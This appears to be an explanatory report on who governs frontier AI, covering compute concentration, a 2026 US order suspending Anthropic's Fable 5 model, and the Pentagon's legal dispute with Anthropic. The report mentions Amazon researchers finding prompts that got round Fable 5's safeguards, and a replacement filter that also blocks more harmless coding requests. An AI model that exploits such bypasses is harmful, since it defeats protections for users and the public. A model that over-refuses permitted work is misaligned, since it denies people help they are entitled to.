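# Who governs AI, technology companies or political leaders, and do social systems matter more than individuals?

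## What does it mean to govern an AI system?

Governing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means making the final decisions about what happens to it. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. A company trains the model by feeding it text and other data and adjusting the weights until the output improves. After training, somebody still has to decide what the model will refuse to do, when to sell it and to whom. A few companies make most of these decisions for the strongest models. Governments can buy from those companies or punish them, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it can also have a model switched off.

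People disagree about whether company executives or political leaders are in charge of AI, and about which of them should be. They also disagree about whether it matters much who is in charge, since either might end up doing roughly what their rivals and institutions push them to do.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier company is one that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. A company releases a model with *open weights* when it publishes the file of numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Otherwise the weights stay on computers that the company owns or rents, and customers send their requests there.

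### Who decides what

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop or limit the action while there is still time. Being able to warn or recommend doesn't count. This definition suits emergencies better than ordinary business, because a company that chooses to train a model settles much about it before there is a problem to detect.

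*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) defines power broadly, as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. On that definition, nearly everyone has some power over everyone else. For example, a state can threaten a data centre's electricity supply, and a company can threaten to move abroad. Having the last word is narrower and easier to check. It means being the party whose decision takes effect when two parties disagree about a particular model on a particular day.

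The answer varies from one decision to the next, because several organisations supply parts of an AI product before it reaches the user. For example, an English hospital might use a model to draft the summaries patients take home on discharge, but own almost none of the technology behind it. The model runs on chips, a market that Nvidia dominates, as Huamani and Madhani report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) fills data centres with chips and rents out their use. A developer such as Anthropic uses that computing power to train the model and sells access to it, often through the same cloud provider. A software firm then builds the application that the doctors use.

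| Decision | Who has the last word in the hospital's case |
|---|---|
| Whether to train the model | The developer, provided it can get chips, electricity and money |
| How the model behaves | The developer, through training and filters; the application's maker adds instructions on top |
| When to release it | Normally the developer |
| Who may use it | The developer and the cloud provider, within limits that governments set |
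| What they may use it for | The developer's terms of use, then medical regulation, then the hospital's own policy |
| Whether to withdraw it | The developer, the cloud provider or the US government for everyone; the hospital for its own wards |

More happens at the hospital's end of the chain than the table suggests. In December 2025 the trade journal HSJ (2025) reported a dispute over whether the medicines regulator had classified an AI discharge-summary tool in England's National Health Service (NHS) as a medical device. English law also requires a formal clinical risk assessment of digital health technologies, but according to BMJ Group nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. A public body can evidently have a formal power and not use it. Hospitals also face pressure from above. In The BMJ's *Coalition urges NHS organisations to refuse to use controversial tech giant’s software*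 (2026), campaigners ask every hospital in England to disobey an NHS instruction to adopt a data platform operated by the American firm Palantir. Their request makes sense only if hospitals can still refuse.

### Switching off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, had fewer. Amazon researchers found prompts that got around some of Fable's safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

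Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. It asked AWS to do the same, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice in which AWS told its customers that access was ending in all regions. British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had already been using Fable 5. Older Anthropic models remained available, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* suggests that British and European companies probably had to go back to them.

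The US government had final authority over the withdrawal, and its decision affected a hospital in another country, through two American companies, in one evening. The hospital could only choose which substitute to use. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this gave Britain no say in the model's removal. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them. Amazon hosted the model, was Anthropic's largest investor, competed with it for the same business customers, and employed the researchers whose finding started these events.

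Control over one of these decisions also brings influence over the others. The government's power to withdraw Fable gave it some influence over how the model behaves and what happens before the next release. During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon had found, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises designated government partners expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day under what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a "fragile truce".

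If the model's weights had been open, a hospital that had downloaded it and ran it on its own machines could have kept using it, whatever Washington or Anthropic decided. So could anyone who had downloaded it to attack computer networks, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that safeguards on such models are easier to remove and their use is harder to monitor. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over how it is used and whether it is withdrawn. This applies to highly capable models too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

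### Company authority and government authority

A company's authority over a model comes from ownership, contracts and knowledge of how the model works. The importance of that knowledge is easy to underrate. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it declined to disclose the model's size, training data or training method, and Singh and Reuel point out that such secrecy makes it harder for any oversight body to hold a company to account. In the Fable dispute, Anthropic could run the reported technique on other models and argue that weaker ones found the same software flaws. An official without similar access and staff would have struggled to test that claim.

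Governments have law, the force behind it, and their budgets, which matter because governments are also customers. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, recounts how Anthropic relied on its contract with the Pentagon to bar the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon asked to be allowed any lawful use, and the company refused. The government first used its purchasing power, when President Donald Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then used a legal designation, labelling the firm a "supply chain risk", which obliged defence contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

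Which part of a government is acting also matters a lot. A president or a minister can act by discretion, deciding a single case quickly and often without giving full reasons. A legislature acts by rule, settling in advance what everyone in a given position must do. A court applies rules to a case and has to explain its decision. The line between discretion and rule blurs, since an official's discretion is usually granted by statute, but the two feel very different to the people subject to them.

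In June 2026 the US government took a voluntary approach to AI developers and then a compulsory one. In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June in the Federal Register, Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before other trusted partners get them. He added that this part of the order should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. (Fried describes the access as a requirement, which the text does not support.) Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control powers to pull a model that was already on sale.

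In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process for this set out in statute. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, because a statute would bind its competitors too. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, gave a different account. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or remove the model, and Amodei had refused.

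Courts move more slowly and do not always agree. In the Pentagon dispute, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the "supply chain risk" label in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend it.

### Who governs, who will, and who should

In arguments about AI, it is easy to confuse who governs it now with who will or should govern it. Who governs AI now is a factual question, and episodes like the Fable shutdown are evidence about it. Who will govern it is a forecast that depends on whether legislatures pass binding rules, how far open-weight models spread, and whether AI comes to build AI faster than any person can check the work. Who should govern it is a question about legitimacy, the right to decide for others, which facts about who holds the chips can't answer.

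Pope Leo XIV made this last point in his 2026 encyclical on AI. In the passage that Fried quotes, he rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". The same could be said of state power. The Commerce Department was able to take a model away from foreign hospitals in an evening, but that doesn't show that it was entitled to or that doing so was wise. People also make the reverse mistake of assuming that because elected governments ought to decide, they already do.

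Forecasts can also serve as excuses. Rhodes (2026) observes in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that AI executives say only government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both point to a race with China. These claims about what will happen let executives and officials avoid the question of what they ought to do.

### The person, the organisation and the system

Even if we knew who made each decision, we would still need to explain why they made it. Explanations come at three levels. The first is the person in the post, including their character, friendships and beliefs. The second is the organisation, including its board, owners and procedures. The third is what surrounds the organisation, which for a company is mostly competition and for a president is mostly a constitution and rival states.

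Events at Nvidia fit all of these. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, had resigned over an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, and the board had turned down his offer to return. On Sunday 22 November 2026, Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board voted for it unanimously hours later, on Monday. Trump said afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

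Porter (2026), in *Trump hands the tech bros control over policy*, attributes this largely to Huang himself, arguing that his personal relationships hold the American AI industry together, so nobody can replace him. An organisational account would start from the board, which alone had the formal power to appoint him and used that power in opposite ways within a week. The president's interest looks less personal once we consider that Nvidia sells the chips nearly everyone in the industry needs and is subject to US export controls, and that the United States is competing with China. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physics. Any president would care who runs Nvidia under those conditions, but it is much less obvious that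 any president would have demanded one particular man back.

The useful test is the "any president" test, which checks whether the outcome would change if a different person held the same post and everything else stayed the same. A single case can't settle this, because no one can repeat the events of November with another president.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each AI company can slow its own work but not that of the others, and that the same is true of countries. If they are right, moving the final decision from a chief executive to a president may change less than it seems, because the president is also in a race, with China instead of a rival firm. Rhodes thinks this powerlessness is an illusion and lists measures that governments could simply adopt, such as standard safety tests before release and compulsory reporting of incidents. The dispute also affects how much it matters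 whether officials use their own discretion or follow rules. An official who can withdraw a model by letter has more room to act on personal judgement, good or bad, than one who must follow a statute.

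## How much control over AI do a few companies have?

A few companies build nearly all of the leading AI models, and a partly different group owns most of the chips they run on. Together, these companies decide what AI can do and when people get it, unless a government intervenes, as the United States did with Fable 5. No single company has that control, because the leaders compete hard with each other and several Chinese firms give away models that are only months behind the best.

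### Models and money

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 91.6%, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. American organisations released 50 and Chinese ones 30. The counts come from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, as it stood on 12 February 2026. Epoch's staff pick notable models by hand, based on technical advances, historical significance or many citations.

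This list gives equal weight to a minor model and one with a billion users, so it is better evidence of who can build AI than of who controls it.

Private money explains much of the companies' lead. US AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026). That total covers venture capital and similar funding for firms that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The total for China was $12.4 billion, but it leaves out state-run investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

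The US government spends far less. It put a total of about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024.

Military spending narrows the gap somewhat, but the government is becoming a large customer for AI rather than a rival developer. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports $7.2 billion of committed spending between September 2023 and March 2026 on federal contracts that mention "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Those contracts could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion, nearly all of it from the Defense Department. By comparison, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion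 on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

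Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Segal gives China 15% and the United States about 75% in May 2025, but those are shares of the performance of chip clusters rather than ownership of all the chips sold.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, so the company that owns a chip is not always the one using it. The table combines estimates of chip use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the main owners named in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

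| Developer | Compute used in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX |

These come to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were working worldwide if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five developers therefore used between about 38% and half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably runs smaller companies' models, or the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

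### Why large AI companies tend to get larger

Training a model is a fixed cost, which a company pays once however many customers it has. If a training run costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million users spends $10 per user, while a company with 1 million users spends $1,000. The smaller company has to charge far more for an equally good model, or lose money.

Real costs are less one-sided, because answering users' questions also takes chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving users. It spent about $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, so research and training cost very roughly $8 for each of its billion or so users. A newcomer with ten million users would have to recover about $800 from each to spend as much on research and training.

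Even companies with enough money may not be able to get the chips they want. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. Four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch thinks the most likely cause was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were buying up capacity.

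Skilled researchers are also scarce. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a working paper by Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, cites figures showing that around 70% of new AI PhDs now go into industry, compared with about 20% two decades ago. Companies compete for the best of them with very large pay offers.

A company with a better model attracts more customers, and their payments buy chips that help train the next model. Customers' use can also show the company where its model fails. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it soon agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI) for up to $15 billion a year.

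In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, to 27%, then 36%, and passes 80% in the fifth year. Epoch calls the illustration naive. The two companies would eventually run short of other people's chips to rent, and could then grow only as fast as factories made new ones.

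Renting also gives the cloud companies power over the developers. Google and Microsoft, like Amazon in the Fable dispute, sell access to the developers' models while building competing ones. In 2025, Anthropic paid its cloud partners about $360 million, or 8% of its revenue, as their share of such sales. The cloud companies also depend on the developers. Anthropic, for example, is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips.

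The newest advantage comes from using AI to build AI. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Anyone can buy access to a coding agent, but only the company that trained a new model can use it before release, and only a company with plenty of chips can run thousands of copies. Segal warns that if AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly, countries that are behind may never catch up. Companies that are behind could also find it impossible to catch up.

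### Does this lead to monopoly?

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two or more could. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

In *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers but thought that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later. Economies of scope arise when one investment serves several markets, as when the same model writes software, translates contracts and answers customers' complaints. They had two main worries. One was that the market might tip, meaning that a small lead reinforces itself until one company has nearly the whole market. The other was that a company might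 integrate vertically, using its strength in one stage of the supply chain, such as cloud computing, to gain an advantage in another, such as models.

So far, no single company has come to dominate the market for frontier models. Vertical integration is further along. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells the applications that use them.

High concentration doesn't prove that a company has market power, which is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing much business. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market may become concentrated because efficient companies win customers. Whether a company has market power also depends on how we define the market. Many companies can supply a chatbot that drafts emails, but very few can supply a model that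 finds serious flaws in well-tested software.

Market power also differs from control over AI. TSMC has a stronger market position than any AI developer, but it makes chips to other companies' designs and has no say in what Claude refuses to do. OpenAI and Anthropic make many more of the decisions that users notice.

### From economic power to political power

In the published version of his essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), Chesterman argues more broadly that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South, because AI is moving economic and, increasingly, political power away from governments. The research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but companies now lead it and release ever more powerful products with little oversight. When governments have tried to apply existing antitrust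 and intellectual property law, he says, the companies' lawyers have hopelessly outmatched theirs.

The Stanford figures support Chesterman on who builds AI. They are weaker evidence that political power has moved from governments to companies, because governments never ran frontier AI systems for companies to take over. Companies built something new, and governments have been slow to acquire authority over it. A government might catch up by passing and enforcing a law. Chesterman also acknowledges in the working paper that some authoritarian governments use technology companies to strengthen their own power.

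Companies can affect what governments do just by being important to the economy. This is *structural power*, influence that comes from others depending on you, without your having to ask or threaten. Imagine a finance minister considering a strict AI law. She expects companies to cancel data centres, share prices to fall and voters to blame her, so she drops the idea before any lobbyist has called. (Lobbying and campaign money add to this influence, but they work differently.)

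The economy depends heavily on AI investment. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. That is almost 1% of the world's output, or as much as 3% of US output, though some of the money is spent elsewhere.

It's much harder to show how often officials hold back because of this, since a law that nobody proposed leaves no record. Chesterman says that states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. That is what we would expect if AI companies had structural power. But some of those governments may have waited because they didn't yet know what to regulate.

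Most of this power belongs to the industry as a whole rather than to any one company. When the US government forced Fable 5 off the market, customers could switch to another model, and nobody had much reason to stop building data centres. A government can punish a single developer without much economic harm, but restricting all of them at once would put far more investment at risk.

### Rivals, prices and open weights

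Each company is less secure than the concentration figures can suggest. Anthropic tripled its revenue in three months, which it could hardly have done if OpenAI's customers had been unable to leave or new customers had seen no alternative. Epoch's ranges for how much compute OpenAI and Google DeepMind had at the end of 2025 overlap so much that we can't be sure which had more. SpaceXAI rents data centres to a competitor, which suggests that a company can buy a lead in compute.

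Users also seem to be getting a good deal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much they would have to be paid to give up all generative AI tools for a month. From the answers, they estimated that by early 2026 the tools were worth $172 billion a year to Americans, beyond what users paid. Stanford HAI notes that this is far more than the tools earn in the United States. A monopolist would try to capture more of that value by charging more. But companies may be keeping prices low now to win customers they hope to charge later.

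The cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*). Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less.

The gap between these open-weight models and the leading models varies by test. Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability at four months in May 2026, up from three months the previous October. On cybersecurity tasks, it found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind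 are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a test they have seen, so the private results may be more reliable.

Open models are good enough for a lot of paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Although Chinese developers' models are nearly as capable, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

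The leading AI companies are only some months ahead of their competitors, which limits their control. A company that refuses to sell an AI capability, or charges too much for it, can expect customers to find something similar elsewhere within a year. But it still decides when the capability first appears and who gets it in the meantime. A few months' head start in finding software flaws could be very valuable to a government or a criminal, even if everyone has the same tool a year later.

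When a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer decide who uses the model or whether it stays available, and it has less control over how the model behaves. Licence conditions don't restore that control, because the company can't cut off users who ignore them. The company still decides whether to train a successor, how to train it and whether to publish its weights. Most of the strong open-weight models come from companies, any of which could stop publishing.

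Chip owners also keep much of their control. Tunguz reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 chip typically holds 80 gigabytes, so just loading the model would take about 35 chips. A large hospital trust or a bank could afford that, but most people would have to use a cloud service, possibly one run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company could refuse to serve them, but that would matter less than Anthropic refusing to sell Claude, because another cloud company could offer the same open model.

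### Control of technology and sovereignty

Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who wrote that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, beyond the reach of regulators. This seems partly right, because companies write the rules for their services, decide who has broken them and shut offenders out. Segal adds that they could set technical standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker country during a tax dispute.

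Sovereignty normally means supreme authority over a territory and its people, backed by force. AI companies have no police, courts or power to tax. If Anthropic bans someone, they can use another company's model, but a person convicted by a state can't choose another state's law. Companies also rely on states to enforce their contracts and protect their property. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon went before American federal judges.

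The East India Company is a useful comparison because it had powers that AI companies lack. In The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda writes that it minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army of some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own. Chesterman, who also makes the comparison, accepts that today's technology companies may not match its economic or military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

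That influence may help a company prevent or soften an order, but not resist one by force. Britain took over the East India Company's lands and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857. The US government got Fable 5 withdrawn by sending a letter.

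## What can the US government force an AI company to do?

The US government can stop an AI company from selling a model, and it can bar the company from government work. Forcing a company to build a model against its will is much harder. Most of what we know comes from two confrontations with Anthropic in 2026: a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude, which is still in the courts, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

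### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, to use AI in more of its work.

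Anthropic gave national security users their own line of models, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers got. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

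In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Other developers accepted this standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

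Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for some of what AI makes possible, so a promise to act lawfully would not rule out much. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of millions of people's movements. With a model, it could study all of those people rather than the few its analysts could cover. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

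Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be claiming that Claude was too dangerous to use while also insisting that it couldn't do without it.

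Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. He signed a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so the Pentagon could keep using products it called a security risk during that time.

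Losing the agreement alone would not have hurt Anthropic much, because it was worth up to $100 million a year, about 1% of the company's $9 billion in annualised revenue at the start of 2026. But Hegseth's wider ban threatened sales to every company that also sells to the Pentagon. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

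### The ruling against the Pentagon

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. One is section 3252 of the military code, which deals with the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person". Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

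On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by imposing the penalty without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252, a law that Lawfare had argued Congress wrote for threats from foreign adversaries.

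Lin was unimpressed by the Pentagon's evidence. Its entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers later backed away from this claim and conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that had become so hostile in the press.

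Lin also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and immediately afterwards the Pentagon was still trying to agree a contract. By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but not that it could then punish the one it had rejected.

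### The ruling for the Pentagon

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, it upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

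Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". In the 2018 act, Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that this describes hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority instead used dictionary meanings, in which to manipulate something is to arrange or control it skilfully and to deny something is to decline to grant it. Under those meanings, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks does both, even with the best intentions, because the definition, Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

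Anthropic had pointed out that it has no "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon has already installed. The majority replied with a better argument than the one in Michael's memorandum: Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions because it can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Inspecting today's model therefore can't settle whether the Pentagon can depend on what Anthropic will build next year.

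Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected Anthropic's other claims. Hegseth had skipped the usual advance notice, citing urgency. The judges held that any mistake in doing so did no harm, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's evidence on 19 March, replied to it, and failed to change Hegseth's mind. They also held that he did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before breaking with Anthropic completely. They agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term.

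Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also argued that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, uses the legislative history to support her, arguing that Congress had different threats in mind when it passed the act.

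Henderson's reading is closer to ordinary usage, since few people would say that a supplier has manipulated a product by openly stating what it is not for. But her reading leaves a gap, because a supplier that openly reserves the right to change a product soldiers depend on creates a real problem for the military, whatever the supplier's motives.

The two courts also drew different conclusions about Hegseth's motive from the same few weeks of events. He tied his threat of 24 February to a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But he then barred contractors from buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military, and he publicly attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", which supports Lin's. He may well have had both motives. The judges did not divide neatly by party. Trump had appointed Katsas and Rao, Joe Biden had appointed Lin, and George H. W. Bush had appointed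 Henderson.

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any other business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). An aircraft manufacturer could therefore use Claude to run its payroll but not to design a fighter for the Pentagon.

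On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

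### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that a commander needs to know before an operation that the software will do what he asks, and that he can't stop halfway to negotiate with a company in San Francisco. Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses the military.

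Cancelling the agreement alone would not have solved this problem. Contractors build Claude into products that they sell to the Pentagon, so the model could still end up inside its systems. This is a good reason for some kind of exclusion, but it is no reason to ban contractors' unrelated business.

There is little evidence that Claude failed the government. Lin examined one of the blocked-task incidents, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. Anthropic said the exchange about the foreign operation was a misunderstanding.

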